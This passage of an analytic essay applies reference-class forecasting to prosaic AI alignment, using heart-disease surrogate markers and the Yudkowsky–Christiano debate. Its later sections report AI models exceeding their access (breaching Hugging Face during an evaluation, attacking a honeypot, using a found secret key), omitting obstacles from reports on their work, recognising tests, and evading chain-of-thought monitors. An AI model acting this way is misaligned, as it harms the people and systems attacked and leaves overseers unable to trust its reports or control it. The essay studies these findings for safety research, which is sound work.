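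6. Apply the same rules to hard-part-first programs. Without them, nobody can tell whether a high failure rate comes from starting with a proxy or from working on something difficult. Two coders should classify each program separately and rate how hard its target looked at the time. They will disagree about some, as people do about early AI and MIRI's work, and those programs should form a group of their own.

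7. Count linked programs once, or give them less weight. Thirty trials of one hypothesis are not 30 independent tests. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, they carry about as much information as 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) independent trials, which is roughly two.

8. Repeat the analysis with rival classes. Critics and defenders should each name the classes they consider relevant before anyone has calculated a rate, and the researchers should report every one. Otherwise people can pick the class that supports them.

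Most of the work would be in archives. The early records will be thinnest for programs that ended quickly, many of which probably failed, so researchers should report how many cases they dropped for lack of documents. Dropping them without saying so would bring survivorship bias back.

### What to record about each case

A success rate is more useful if it comes with the conditions under which programs succeeded. One is whether anyone tested the target directly, and how long that took. Another is whether people could try again after a failure, since a bad proxy does less harm when people can recover from the mistake. A third is how strongly people optimized for the proxy. A quantity that researchers observe may track the target well until promotions or payments depend on it.

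Four of the programs already described differ a good deal on these features:

| Program | Did anyone test the target directly? | Could people try again after a failure? | How strongly did people optimize for the proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body counts in Vietnam | Only through the course of the war | Hardly | Very strongly, because careers depended on it |
| Drugs for irregular heartbeats | Yes, but after doctors had prescribed them widely | Yes, with other drugs | Fairly strongly, because companies needed it for approval |
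| Speech recognition after 1986 | Yes, by comparing transcripts with what people said | Yes, cheaply | Very strongly, because every group took the same tests |
| Candidate genes | Yes, in much larger samples many years later | Yes | Moderately, because positive results were easier to publish |

Speech researchers optimized as hard as the officers in Vietnam did, but their optimization did little harm because the test was close to the target and used recordings the systems had not seen. So strong optimization may matter mainly when the proxy differs from the target in ways that can be exploited. Four cases chosen because they are well known can suggest that idea but can't test it.

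Coders should also record whether people could have named a way for the proxy to improve without the target improving. In their 1996 article *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, Fleming and DeMets describe several ways this happens in medicine. The marker may be a by-product of the disease that plays no part in the harm. The disease may also harm patients by routes that bypass the marker. Or the treatment may have side effects unrelated to the disease, which Fleming and DeMets consider the most important possibility. They also describe the reverse case, in which a treatment helps patients without changing the marker, as timolol did.

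A small reference class can't support an analysis of many features. Three yes-or-no features give eight combinations, so a class of ten programs would have about one program per combination, and any pattern among the failures would probably be due to chance.

### Heart-disease markers from the 1980s

Medicine is a good small-scale test of the procedure, because doctors published lists of possible markers long before trials had tested most of them. Wells (1982), in *Coronary Heart Disease*, a paper for a British institute founded by the drug industry, reproduces an official list of ten risk factors, half of them labelled "unproven", including stress and soft tap water. Wells also discusses two forms of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, and the clotting protein fibrinogen. The review *New perspectives on cardiovascular risk factors* (1987) covers many of the same factors and adds that men married to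 more highly educated women were more vulnerable. Old lists like these preserve candidates, such as soft tap water and a wife's education, that cautionary tales leave out.

Suppose the rule admits any bodily measurement that both sources link to heart disease and that a treatment might change. Six measurements qualify: blood pressure, LDL, HDL, blood sugar (both sources list diabetes), fibrinogen and weight. Both sources list predictors of disease, and doctors were not yet treating all six to protect the heart, so the class consists of plausible proxies, some of which had few backers at the time.

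Blood pressure has the best record. Fleming and DeMets report that an early program for treating mildly raised blood pressure reduced deaths by 17%. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* reproduces a trial report that cites 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger reductions in blood pressure went with larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths. According to *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, specialists consider blood pressure the closest thing they have to a "gold standard" proxy.

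LDL looked like a much worse proxy at first. Early trials mostly measured total cholesterol, of which LDL is the largest part. Wells cites a trial of the drug clofibrate in which cholesterol fell by 9% and non-fatal heart attacks by 25%, but cardiovascular deaths did not fall. Fleming and DeMets describe a pooled analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering diets and drugs, in which deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and deaths overall rose by 1%. Then a Scandinavian trial found that simvastatin, one of a newer group of drugs called statins, reduced cholesterol by 25% and deaths by 30%. In 2010 a pooled analysis of 26 statin trials of about 170,000 people confirmed that lowering LDL with statins saves lives.

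HDL, by contrast, turned out to be a poor target for drugs. People with more of it have less heart disease, and in 1999 a trial of gemfibrozil in 2,531 men with low HDL found 22% fewer heart attacks and coronary deaths, although LDL did not change. But in 2006 Pfizer stopped a large trial of torcetrapib, which raised HDL by about 72%, because more patients were dying on the drug than in the control group. *Assessment of the Role of Niacin in Managing Cardiovascular Disease Outcomes* found no evidence that niacin, which also raises HDL, helps people whose LDL is already controlled with statins. A later drug of the same type as torcetrapib did prevent some heart attacks, but probably by lowering other cholesterol.

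The remaining three, blood sugar, weight and fibrinogen, are harder to score. In 1998 a British trial of tighter blood sugar control in diabetes reported 16% fewer heart attacks, just short of statistical significance. In 2009 a pooled analysis of four trials found 15% fewer heart attacks but no fewer deaths. In 2013 a long trial of weight loss through diet and exercise found no benefit to the heart. In 2023 a trial of the weight-loss drug semaglutide in 17,604 people with heart disease found 20% fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, though the drug may work partly through effects other than weight loss. Researchers never tested fibrinogen well because they lacked a suitable long-term drug that lowers it alone. In 2002 a trial of bezafibrate, which lowers both fibrinogen and blood fats, found no clear reduction in heart disease and strokes combined.

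| Marker | Fewer heart attacks or strokes, as judged in 2000 | Fewer heart attacks or strokes, as judged in 2025 | Fewer deaths, as judged in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LDL cholesterol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HDL cholesterol | Yes | No | No |
| Blood sugar | Not shown | Yes | No |
| Fibrinogen | Not tested | Not shown | Not shown |
| Weight | Not tested | Yes | Not confirmed |
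| Successes | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The two deadlines give similar totals, but HDL counts as a success only at the first, and blood sugar and weight only at the second. Judging by deaths halves the 2025 success rate. Another coder could reasonably change an entry or two, and no cardiologist could do the scoring blind.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a much stricter standard. Once a doctor knows how a patient's marker has changed, learning which treatment the patient received should reveal nothing more about the patient's risk. In simplified form,

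P(death | marker history, treatment) = P(death | marker history).

None of the six markers meets Prentice's standard for every treatment. Even with blood pressure, a trial published in 2008 found that two drugs together lowered it further than one alone but prevented no more heart attacks, strokes or deaths. The success rate by this standard is therefore zero out of six, although doctors have used several of these markers to find treatments that save lives.

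Prentice did not expect any marker to work for all treatments. He thought blood pressure might work for comparing blood pressure drugs but probably not for comparing cholesterol drugs. So a better unit than "blood pressure" might be "lowering blood pressure with diuretics" (an older type of drug). That would split each marker into several cases with different results, though many of those cases would be linked.

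Irregular heartbeats, the most famous failure, don't qualify for this class. They are not among the ten official factors or in the summary of the 1987 review, probably because they mattered most in people who had already had a heart attack. Adding them because the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial went badly would be selecting on the outcome. Widening the rule to include markers that researchers used in trials with heart patients would be a fair way to add them.

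The wider rule would also admit ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Wittes, Lakatos and Probstfield, 1989) gives it as an example of a proxy. Fleming and DeMets report that some drugs that help a failing heart pump also prolong life, but that 29% of patients taking milrinone died, compared with 23% of those on placebo. Because this record is mixed, ejection fraction could count as a success or a failure. If irregular heartbeats count as a failure, the success rate for deaths would be two or three out of eight.

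Lists compiled as warnings give a different impression. Healthy Skepticism, an organization, has a table of drugs that improved a marker while patients did worse. The table includes clofibrate, which lowered cholesterol, but its criterion excludes statins, which also lower cholesterol but save lives. Fleming and DeMets collected ten examples of markers that had failed or might mislead, and at least three look different today. One was cholesterol, and another was blood pressure in people taking calcium channel blockers, which Fleming and DeMets feared might cause heart attacks. In 2002, a trial with more than 33,000 people found that one of these drugs prevented heart attacks as well as a diuretic did, although it led to more heart failure. The third was the amount of HIV in the blood, which US regulators now accept as a basis for full approval of HIV drugs. The warnings were sensible in 1996,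 but anyone who copied the list today would count some successes as failures.

### What a small class can show

Suppose that researchers follow every step and end up with ten tractable-first programs, of which four succeeded. Statisticians can work out what this implies about the true success rate by first treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which they call a uniform prior. After s successes in n cases, the average estimate becomes

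(s + 1) / (n + 2),

or 5/12, about 42%. There is a 95% chance that the true rate is between about 17% and 69%. A critic who thinks four-fifths of such programs fail and a defender who thinks only two-fifths do could both accept the result.

| Successes | Average estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 6 | 38% | 10% to 71% |
| 4 of 6 | 63% | 29% to 90% |
| 4 of 10 | 42% | 17% to 69% |
| 40 of 100 | 40% | 31% to 50% |

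Comparing two approaches takes even more cases. If four of ten tractable-first programs succeeded and two of ten hard-part-first programs did, there would be about an 82% chance that the tractable-first approach really had the higher success rate. If 40 of 100 and 20 of 100 succeeded, the chance would be above 99%.

A small class can still narrow disagreement. Suppose a pessimist estimates the success rate at 20% and an optimist at 80%, each as firmly as if the estimate rested on five earlier cases. After seeing four successes in ten, the pessimist should move to 33% and the optimist to 53%. These calculations account only for sampling error. They assume independent programs, correct coding and a class that resembles the new case, so the real uncertainty is larger.

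### Objections to outside views

Reference classes are popular among AI forecasters, some of whom think others misuse them. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, argued that forecasters should stop using the phrase "outside view". He had once recommended the outside view himself, but had since heard people apply the phrase to extending trends, deferring to experts, distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction, and several other habits. He noted that people called one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive both an outside view and an inside view. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and thought the other habits gained undeserved credibility from studies that had tested something else.

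Kokotajlo asked people to name the method they were using, and did not object to reference classes. Anyone who follows the procedure names their method, because they have to state the class, the source of the cases and the rule for success. One reader replied that people usually make clear which outside view they mean, and that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would fix most of the problem.

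Kokotajlo gives the example of someone who notices a bias toward some conclusion and moves their estimate away from it by an amount that merely feels right. A reader does the same thing if they become somewhat more optimistic about prosaic alignment after learning that lists of failures are selective. Drawing cases from a dated list avoids having to guess the size of the correction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected Kokotajlo's advice to backfire, with people saying "reference class forecasting" while still choosing whichever class gave the answer they wanted. He complained about forecasters who pick five "relevant" historical events that all ended the same way and announce that a sixth will too. Choosing cases from somebody else's list, by features visible at the start, prevents forecasters from picking them by how they ended. Five cases would also prove little. The small-sample calculation shows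 that even if five fairly drawn programs had all failed, the true success rate could easily be as high as 40%.

His other objection is harder to answer. He noted that the experiments in which outside views did well asked people about one more case of the same kind, such as how late they would finish buying Christmas presents, given how late they had finished in earlier years. He proposed that if a new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another, the argument is only an analogy. Another reader answered that this is a matter of degree, since even the assumption that this Christmas will resemble the last ten is a judgment. That is true, but some new cases differ from their class far more than this Christmas differs from the last ten. Recording features doesn't remove this problem, though it lets researchers see how unusual a new case is. For example, if nobody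 can safely test whether a very advanced AI is aligned, a class of research programs whose targets people could test may offer only an analogy.

People on LessWrong use the phrase "reference class tennis" for a dispute in which each side keeps responding to the other's reference class by proposing a different one. Reference classes are supposed to help people who don't trust each other's reasoning, but they don't help if those people can't agree on the class. One suggestion is to estimate the rate in each of many classes, weight the estimates, and see how much the answer depends on the weights. Another is to break the question into smaller ones that have better records.

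Naming the classes in advance stops either side from introducing a new one after seeing the results. If all the classes had failure rates between 55% and 65%, the choice among them would matter little. But if 70% of medical programs failed and only 30% of engineering programs did, a critic could say that alignment is more like medicine, and a defender could say that it is more like engineering. Counting more programs of either kind would not show which of them was right.

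## How much should the historical record count in judging alignment research?

Critics of prosaic alignment can refuse to argue about reference classes. Their best reply is that their case rests on an account of how good results on today's AI could lead to disaster with later systems, not on a failure rate. On this view, historical examples such as the body counts and heart drugs only illustrate that account, and removing them all would not weaken the case.

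### The mechanism

Yudkowsky gives the fullest version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He begins by arguing that developers can't let a dangerously capable AI try to kill or deceive its operators and then correct it, because they may not survive the first attempt. They have to train and test AI where its failures do little harm, then rely on its good behavior carrying over to situations where a failure would be fatal.

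Yudkowsky expects that success in aligning weaker AI won't carry over to more capable AI. A more capable AI has options it never had in training, and some problems may first appear when an AI has a real chance of overpowering its makers. An AI that understands its situation can behave well to pass tests. If its abilities rise quickly, many safeguards may fail at about the same time.

Selective citation is not a valid objection to an argument of this kind or to Wentworth's models. But each step of the argument needs evidence, and Yudkowsky supports one of the most important steps with a precedent. Natural selection shaped humans to leave descendants, but once they were clever enough, they invented contraception. He calls this "our one data point" because it is the only known case of an optimization process producing general intelligence.

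The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that he thinks animal breeding is a closer match for AI training than evolution is, because breeders choose traits deliberately. He guesses that people bred for friendliness would stay friendly across the range of behavior humans show now. Other critics of the evolution comparison prefer to compare AI training to learning within a single human lifetime. Even if evolution belongs to the right class, one failure in one case is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 16% to 99%, by the method used earlier for small classes.

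Yudkowsky also has theoretical reasons. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they make its predictions fail, but nothing corrects a wrong goal if the AI behaves well in every training situation. His case depends mainly on reasons like this one, which people can assess without knowing any history.

Plausible mechanisms have misled well-informed people, including the cardiologists who trusted the heart drugs, Pierce on speech recognition and Chomsky on counting words. These cases are also memorable ones, so they can't show how often such arguments fail, but they are a reason to ask what else could affect the outcome.

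A reader can combine the two kinds of evidence by starting from a historical failure rate and adjusting it for the mechanism. Suppose that fair reference classes gave failure rates between 40% and 70%. The table shows how likely failure would be after the adjustment:

| Strength of the arguments about mechanism | Starting from 40% | Starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 in favor of failure | 87% | 96% |
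| Evenly balanced | 40% | 70% |
| 10 to 1 against failure | 6% | 19% |

The choice of class changes the odds of failure by a factor of 3.5, while the two views of the mechanism differ by a factor of 100. The historical record therefore matters most to people who find the arguments about mechanism evenly balanced. The calculation also requires the historical record and the arguments about mechanism to be separate evidence. Someone counts the heart drugs twice if they learned from them that proxies can mislead and also cite them as a precedent.

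### When nobody can run the final test

Critics who still want to use history can argue that most of the precedents are too encouraging, because researchers in those fields could eventually measure what they cared about. Cardiologists counted deaths, and speech researchers compared transcripts with what people had said. If Yudkowsky is right, alignment researchers rely on proxies and have no final test on the target before everything depends on it.

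A failure rate can only include cases whose outcomes are known. We can calculate one from cases where people couldn't test the whole system beforehand but later learned whether it worked, as with space telescopes. Engineers checked the Hubble telescope's main mirror with a wrongly assembled instrument and dismissed two others that showed an error. After the launch in 1990, its pictures were blurred, and astronauts fitted a correction in 1993. The James Webb telescope, launched in 2021, had to unfold in space and would be too far away for astronauts to repair, but it worked.

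These are only two cases, and alignment is harder than both in some ways. Engineers understand optics well, and a mirror doesn't change shape when someone measures it. Alignment researchers may also have little time. Yudkowsky thinks that a single attempt with unlimited time would be a very hard challenge by historical standards, as would unlimited attempts before a deadline, and that alignment has both a single attempt and a deadline. A reference class that must meet more of these conditions contains fewer cases, and one that must meet all of them contains only alignment.

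Hard-part-first research also has an untestable target. A mathematical theory of alignment couldn't be fully tested before its first critical use, and it might rest on an assumption that real AI systems don't satisfy. A theory that explained why an AI stays safe as it becomes more capable would have an advantage over a list of passed tests, which can't explain this, but nobody has such a theory. MIRI tried to describe an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown, and Yudkowsky reports that the attempt failed. Christiano considers this weak evidence that the problem is unsolvable, since very few people have worked on it and MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established fields solve routinely.

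### What experiments can teach

Christiano thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI will permanently take control from humanity. He also accepts much of the streetlight complaint, and says many alignment projects don't help with the key difficulties, partly because people drift toward whatever is most tractable.

Christiano's main objection is that Yudkowsky conflates having to get alignment right on the first critical try with being unable to learn from earlier failures. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second, and expects people to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error". Researchers can build small models that show a particular failure, and they can set standards, which nobody can meet yet, for understanding a model's internal workings. This argument is the best defense of prosaic alignment because it explains how work on proxies could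 help even if the target stays out of reach.

Yudkowsky allows for early experiments, but only if researchers can predict every dangerous problem that will appear later, produce all of them early in the laboratory, and find solutions there that still work on the real system. He also makes a rough guess that if deceiving the operators is about average in how early it appears, around half of all the problems will first appear after it and so be hidden.

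Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance. They will lose anyway if they can't solve it, and solving it would let them look for the remaining problems. He also doesn't expect a sudden leap, because developers keep training AI as its abilities gradually increase. If so, each generation of models is a fairly close guide to the next, although small changes can still add up to a large one.

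Anyone who blames proxies for failure also needs to explain where they succeed. The claim that proxies break when people optimize for them would have wrongly predicted that speech recognition would fail. Yudkowsky's version is more careful because it allows for safety methods working well until AI becomes dangerous, but that makes it compatible with almost any success on current models. A critic who holds this view should be able to name a result, other than an avoided catastrophe, that would count against it.

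Christiano concedes that companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI without solving alignment, which weakens the defense in practice. In most fields, people have to fix a product that doesn't work, but nothing would force these companies to solve alignment until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder for science. A company could therefore have good experiments available and still ignore the results.

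### A failure people could learn from

The events of summer 2026 support both sides. In July, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models, during an evaluation, had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed data, and the AI agent then gained wider access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI said that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that it had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the evaluation.

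About six weeks later, OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model's tests and risks, describes a test that OpenAI built in response to the breach. OpenAI gave models hacking exercises that were extremely hard or impossible, and placed a second copy of the answer, called a honeypot, in nearby equipment that the models had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol made a serious attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of attempts.

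OpenAI's training penalized cheating on other tasks but didn't include honeypots built to match this test. In another test, which the company built after training Astra, models doing office work encountered a warning or a denied request. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. New tests like these resemble the unseen recordings that gave a fair measure of speech recognition systems.

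This is the kind of learning Christiano described. A model failed in the real world, people survived it, and the next model did much better on a test of the same behavior. But OpenAI built the honeypot test only after its models had attacked another company, so the lesson would have come too late if the attack had done irreversible harm. OpenAI also cautions that the honeypot result is limited evidence about other tasks.

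### Tests that models recognize

OpenAI also tried to estimate how Astra would behave in ordinary use. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company, had Astra and Sol redo the last step of each, and used an AI monitor to flag misbehavior. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra found a secret access key while investigating duplicate notifications and used it without permission to read workplace messages.

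The drop looks too large to be chance, but a flaw in the measurement could explain part of it. The monitor judged misbehavior by reading each model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. Astra could therefore be flagged less often because it misbehaves less, or because its chain of thought contains less evidence of misbehavior.

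Astra's chain of thought also showed awareness of a possible test more often than Sol's did, in 9.6% of tasks compared with 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had shown this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that test awareness doesn't explain the improvement, although a model could have been aware without putting it into words.

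Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, drew a harsher conclusion from its own tests of Astra. Because the model so often recognized the tests, Apollo judged that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" either way, according to Transformer, an online publication about AI.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a model's ability to recognize tests weakens the evidence from passing them. Suppose a safe model passes each test 99% of the time, while a dangerous model that can't recognize tests passes 40%. Ten passes in a row then favor "safe" over "dangerous" by about 8,600 to 1. If the dangerous model instead recognizes 95% of tests and always behaves well in those, it passes 97% of the time, and ten passes favor "safe" by only about 1.2 to 1. A single failure is still informative, because the dangerous model fails three times as often as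 the safe one. Critics can therefore give failures much more weight than passes without being inconsistent, as long as they have grounds to think the model recognizes most tests.

The trend continued in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two newer models, and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) summarizes its main findings. The new Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Both new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they more often left known obstacles out of reports on their work.

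Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews such documents, argues that "similar scores indicate we are losing ground", because the tests are becoming more misleading and the challenge is growing. He is right that the same score means less when a model recognizes more tests. But recognizing a test doesn't always change what a model does, and nobody has measured how much of the newer model's score depends on that recognition.

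These findings are relevant to the disagreement about deception. Models began to recognize tests while their failures were still survivable, as Christiano expected, so researchers can study the problem now. But other problems are harder to find in a model that recognizes tests, which is why Yudkowsky expected so many to stay hidden.

### Scoring the field

The table scores prosaic alignment on the three features that distinguished earlier programs from one another. Each feature needs two scores, because the field's methods apply to current AI but its critics worry about later systems.

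| | Can anyone test the target directly? | Can people try again after a failure? | How strongly do people optimize for the proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models in 2026 | Partly, through realistic simulations and real incidents | Usually, as after the Hugging Face breach | Strongly, though some tests are new to the model |
| AI able to cause an irreversible catastrophe | Not safely | Not after the worst failures | Probably even more strongly, since the AI itself may try to pass |

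Companies have a commercial reason to want good scores. Transformer reports that OpenAI launched Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Training also rewards models for pleasing their graders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks the newer Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, even when the user wanted something else. That is one commentator's impression, but it fits Yudkowsky's warning in *AGI Ruin* that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts produces a mixture of better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

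*The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*, a talk by a doctoral student in philosophy, identifies a more basic weakness in tests that ask a language model what it would do in an imagined situation. An agent built on the same model sees different inputs and can take real actions, so the model's answers may not predict the agent's behavior. The talk makes the streetlight charge without any historical precedent, by explaining how the answers could improve while the behavior doesn't. The criticism doesn't apply to every safety test, since the honeypot test recorded what models did.

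When applied to current models, prosaic alignment scores somewhere between speech recognition and the heart drugs. When applied to an AI that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, it scores at least as badly as the body counts in Vietnam. Its defenders and critics can accept both scores and still disagree about how well lessons from current models will carry over to such an AI.

### From smaller models to larger ones

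Researchers can partly check this by comparing models of different ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the cheapest. Cost is only a rough guide to size. OpenAI tested all three, along with GPT-6 Astra, in simulated workplaces where careless actions could leak data or spend money. It ran each test with and without a written policy on when the model should ask the user for approval.

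| Model | Misaligned outcomes without the policy | Misaligned outcomes with the policy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 12% |

A team that had tried the policy only on Luna would have predicted its effect on Sol quite well but greatly overestimated its effect on Astra, mainly because Astra made far fewer mistakes to begin with. The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks at all (4.3% without it and 4.5% with it). The overestimate would have been harmless here, but it shows that the size of an effect can carry over within one family of models and not to the next.

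The move from GPT-6 Astra to the GPT-6.2 models also had mixed results. Most alignment scores did not worsen, but Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had to adjust both new models after finding that they were easier to talk into breaking safety rules. These comparisons are between finished products that differ in many ways, so they are weaker evidence than tests of one method on models that differ only in size. They also provide little evidence about Yudkowsky's central worry, since none of these models has had a realistic opportunity to overpower humanity.

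### High stakes don't choose an agenda

People sometimes argue that the stakes settle the question, because if failure could mean human extinction, researchers should work directly on the hard part rather than spend their time on proxies.

Higher stakes are a strong reason to spend more on alignment in total, but not to prefer one agenda over another. Let V be the value of avoiding a catastrophe. Suppose that another $10 million would raise the chance of avoiding it by p if spent on prosaic alignment, and by h if spent on hard-part-first work. The two grants are worth pV and hV, so hard-part-first work is the better choice if h is greater than p, however large V is. Raising the stakes tenfold makes both grants ten times as valuable.

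Stakes can affect the choice when an agenda has other benefits. Prosaic alignment also makes current products more reliable, and that is worth some amount s. Hard-part-first work is then better if

(h − p)V > s.

If h is even slightly greater than p, a large enough V outweighs the benefit to products. So someone who supports prosaic work mainly for its everyday usefulness should consider the stakes. But if p is greater than h, higher stakes strengthen the case for prosaic work.

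Much of the disagreement about p and h is about how hard alignment is. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it is moderately hard and a 40% chance that it is very hard. If it is moderately hard, the prosaic grant adds five percentage points to the chance of success and the hard-part-first grant adds nothing. If it is very hard, the prosaic grant adds nothing and the hard-part-first grant adds two points. On average, the prosaic grant adds 3 points and the other adds 0.8. Hard-part-first work becomes the better choice only if the chance that alignment is very hard exceeds about 71%. Someone with Yudkowsky's views would put it well above that. These figures apply only to the next grant, and an agenda that already has most of the money may gain less from more of it.

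A grant could also have a negative effect, making p less than zero, if good scores on proxies persuade a company to release a dangerous AI sooner. Yudkowsky makes a milder version of this complaint. He thinks most people in the field work on "problems on which they can appear to succeed", and that another billion dollars would mostly produce noise that hides what little progress there is. If he is right, this is a much better argument against prosaic alignment than the size of the stakes. It is a claim about the effects of research, so it needs evidence about what companies do with safety results.

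A desperate situation can also tempt people to bet on one convenient assumption, for example that a simple training method will be enough or that there is an elegant theory to find. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that this is a mistake. He says that even if alignment turns out to be easy, people will probably have guessed the wrong reason. He recommends work that would improve the odds in many situations.

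High stakes raise the standard for releasing an AI. A test that is right 90% of the time may be good enough for choosing research ideas, but it is far too unreliable for deciding whether an AI that could cause a catastrophe is safe to use.

### The optimists' list

Some people who think AI risk is exaggerated also choose their historical examples selectively. In a 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared fear of AI to the myth of Prometheus, who gave people fire. He wrote that fire can burn down cities but also became a foundation of civilization. In a public debate the same year, Yann LeCun said that Socrates thought writing would damage people's memories, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once believed passengers couldn't breathe on a train going 50 kilometers an hour. He also mentioned a website that collects mistaken warnings about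 technology from old newspapers.

A critic of this reasoning named it the "argument from overestimation". The argument is that people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies, AI is a new technology, and so people are probably overestimating its risks. The examples are all technologies that turned out to be acceptably safe, which is why people now find the warnings funny. They leave out passenger airships, some pesticides and certain food additives, because the warnings about those were right. They also omit leaded gasoline, which doctors warned in the 1920s would poison people. The last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

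The cases in the optimists' list are chosen by their outcome, as in a list of streetlight failures, but with the opposite result. Some technologies also became safe because people took the warnings seriously and passed laws or changed designs, so a good outcome doesn't prove that a warning was wrong. And no list of past technologies can include one that wiped out humanity, because nobody would be left to write it. People would have an unbroken record of surviving new technologies even if several had carried a serious risk of extinction.

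LeCun was answering Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, who had said that AI is unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself. Anyone who rejects the optimists' examples for that reason should apply the same test to the pessimists'. If AI is too different from trains for their safety record to matter, it is probably too different from heart drugs as well. A critic can still accept one precedent and reject the other, but has to say which similarity to AI matters.

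### Using cases without counting them

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, argued in 2024 that people should mostly stop relying on analogies in discussions of AI risk. He collected ten examples from well-known people, who compared AI to an alien species, an engineered virus, nuclear weapons and other things. He thought such comparisons can make people feel they have a model of how AI will behave when they have only an image.

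Barnett's best example is a comparison made by Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk. She likened training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear off its owner's face as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee example shows misalignment is possible, but sees no reason to think it a better guide than the dog to how likely misalignment is. He would accept analogies as evidence if people first searched for all the relevant cases, including those that suggest the opposite.

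Barnett wanted detailed arguments about AI itself instead of analogies. One reader replied that these arguments depend on comparisons too. When Barnett called his own expectations a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, he was assuming that the future will resemble the recent past, and an explicit analogy at least makes that assumption visible. Another reader suggested pairing each analogy with a plausible rival and explaining which fits better. Writers could easily do this for streetlight failures. If they mention the heart drugs, they could also mention blood pressure, a convenient proxy that worked, and say which of the two a particular safety test resembles.

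Business readers have a similar problem, since most business histories are about companies that succeeded. Commoncog's *Stop Worrying About Survivorship Bias With This One Weird Trick*, written in late 2025, recommends reading history for examples of how a concept works in practice rather than for lessons or frequencies. It draws on the psychologist Rand Spiro, who found that expert doctors compare a new patient with pieces of many earlier cases, because the same disease can look very different in different people. Doctors can use a published case even though journals prefer unusual ones, because they aren't using it to estimate how common the disease is. On this view, one case can show at most that "this is something that can happen".

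The article's other evidence is that famous investors such as Warren Buffett read a great deal of business history. This is weak evidence because unsuccessful investors may read just as much of it. The selection of cases also still matters when people read for patterns. A doctor who had studied only fatal cases would know many signs of danger but few of recovery, and might see danger everywhere. Someone who reads only about failed proxies has the same problem and needs cases such as speech recognition to learn what a working proxy looks like.

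Read this way, the heart drugs raise a question about OpenAI's monitor even if they are unrepresentative. Training may have made Astra misbehave less, or it may have mainly changed what Astra writes in its chain of thought. Researchers could investigate this by having people who can't see the chain of thought judge both models' actions on the same tasks. If Astra's advantage shrank a great deal, the number of flags would have been a poor proxy for misbehavior, regardless of what happened with the heart drugs.
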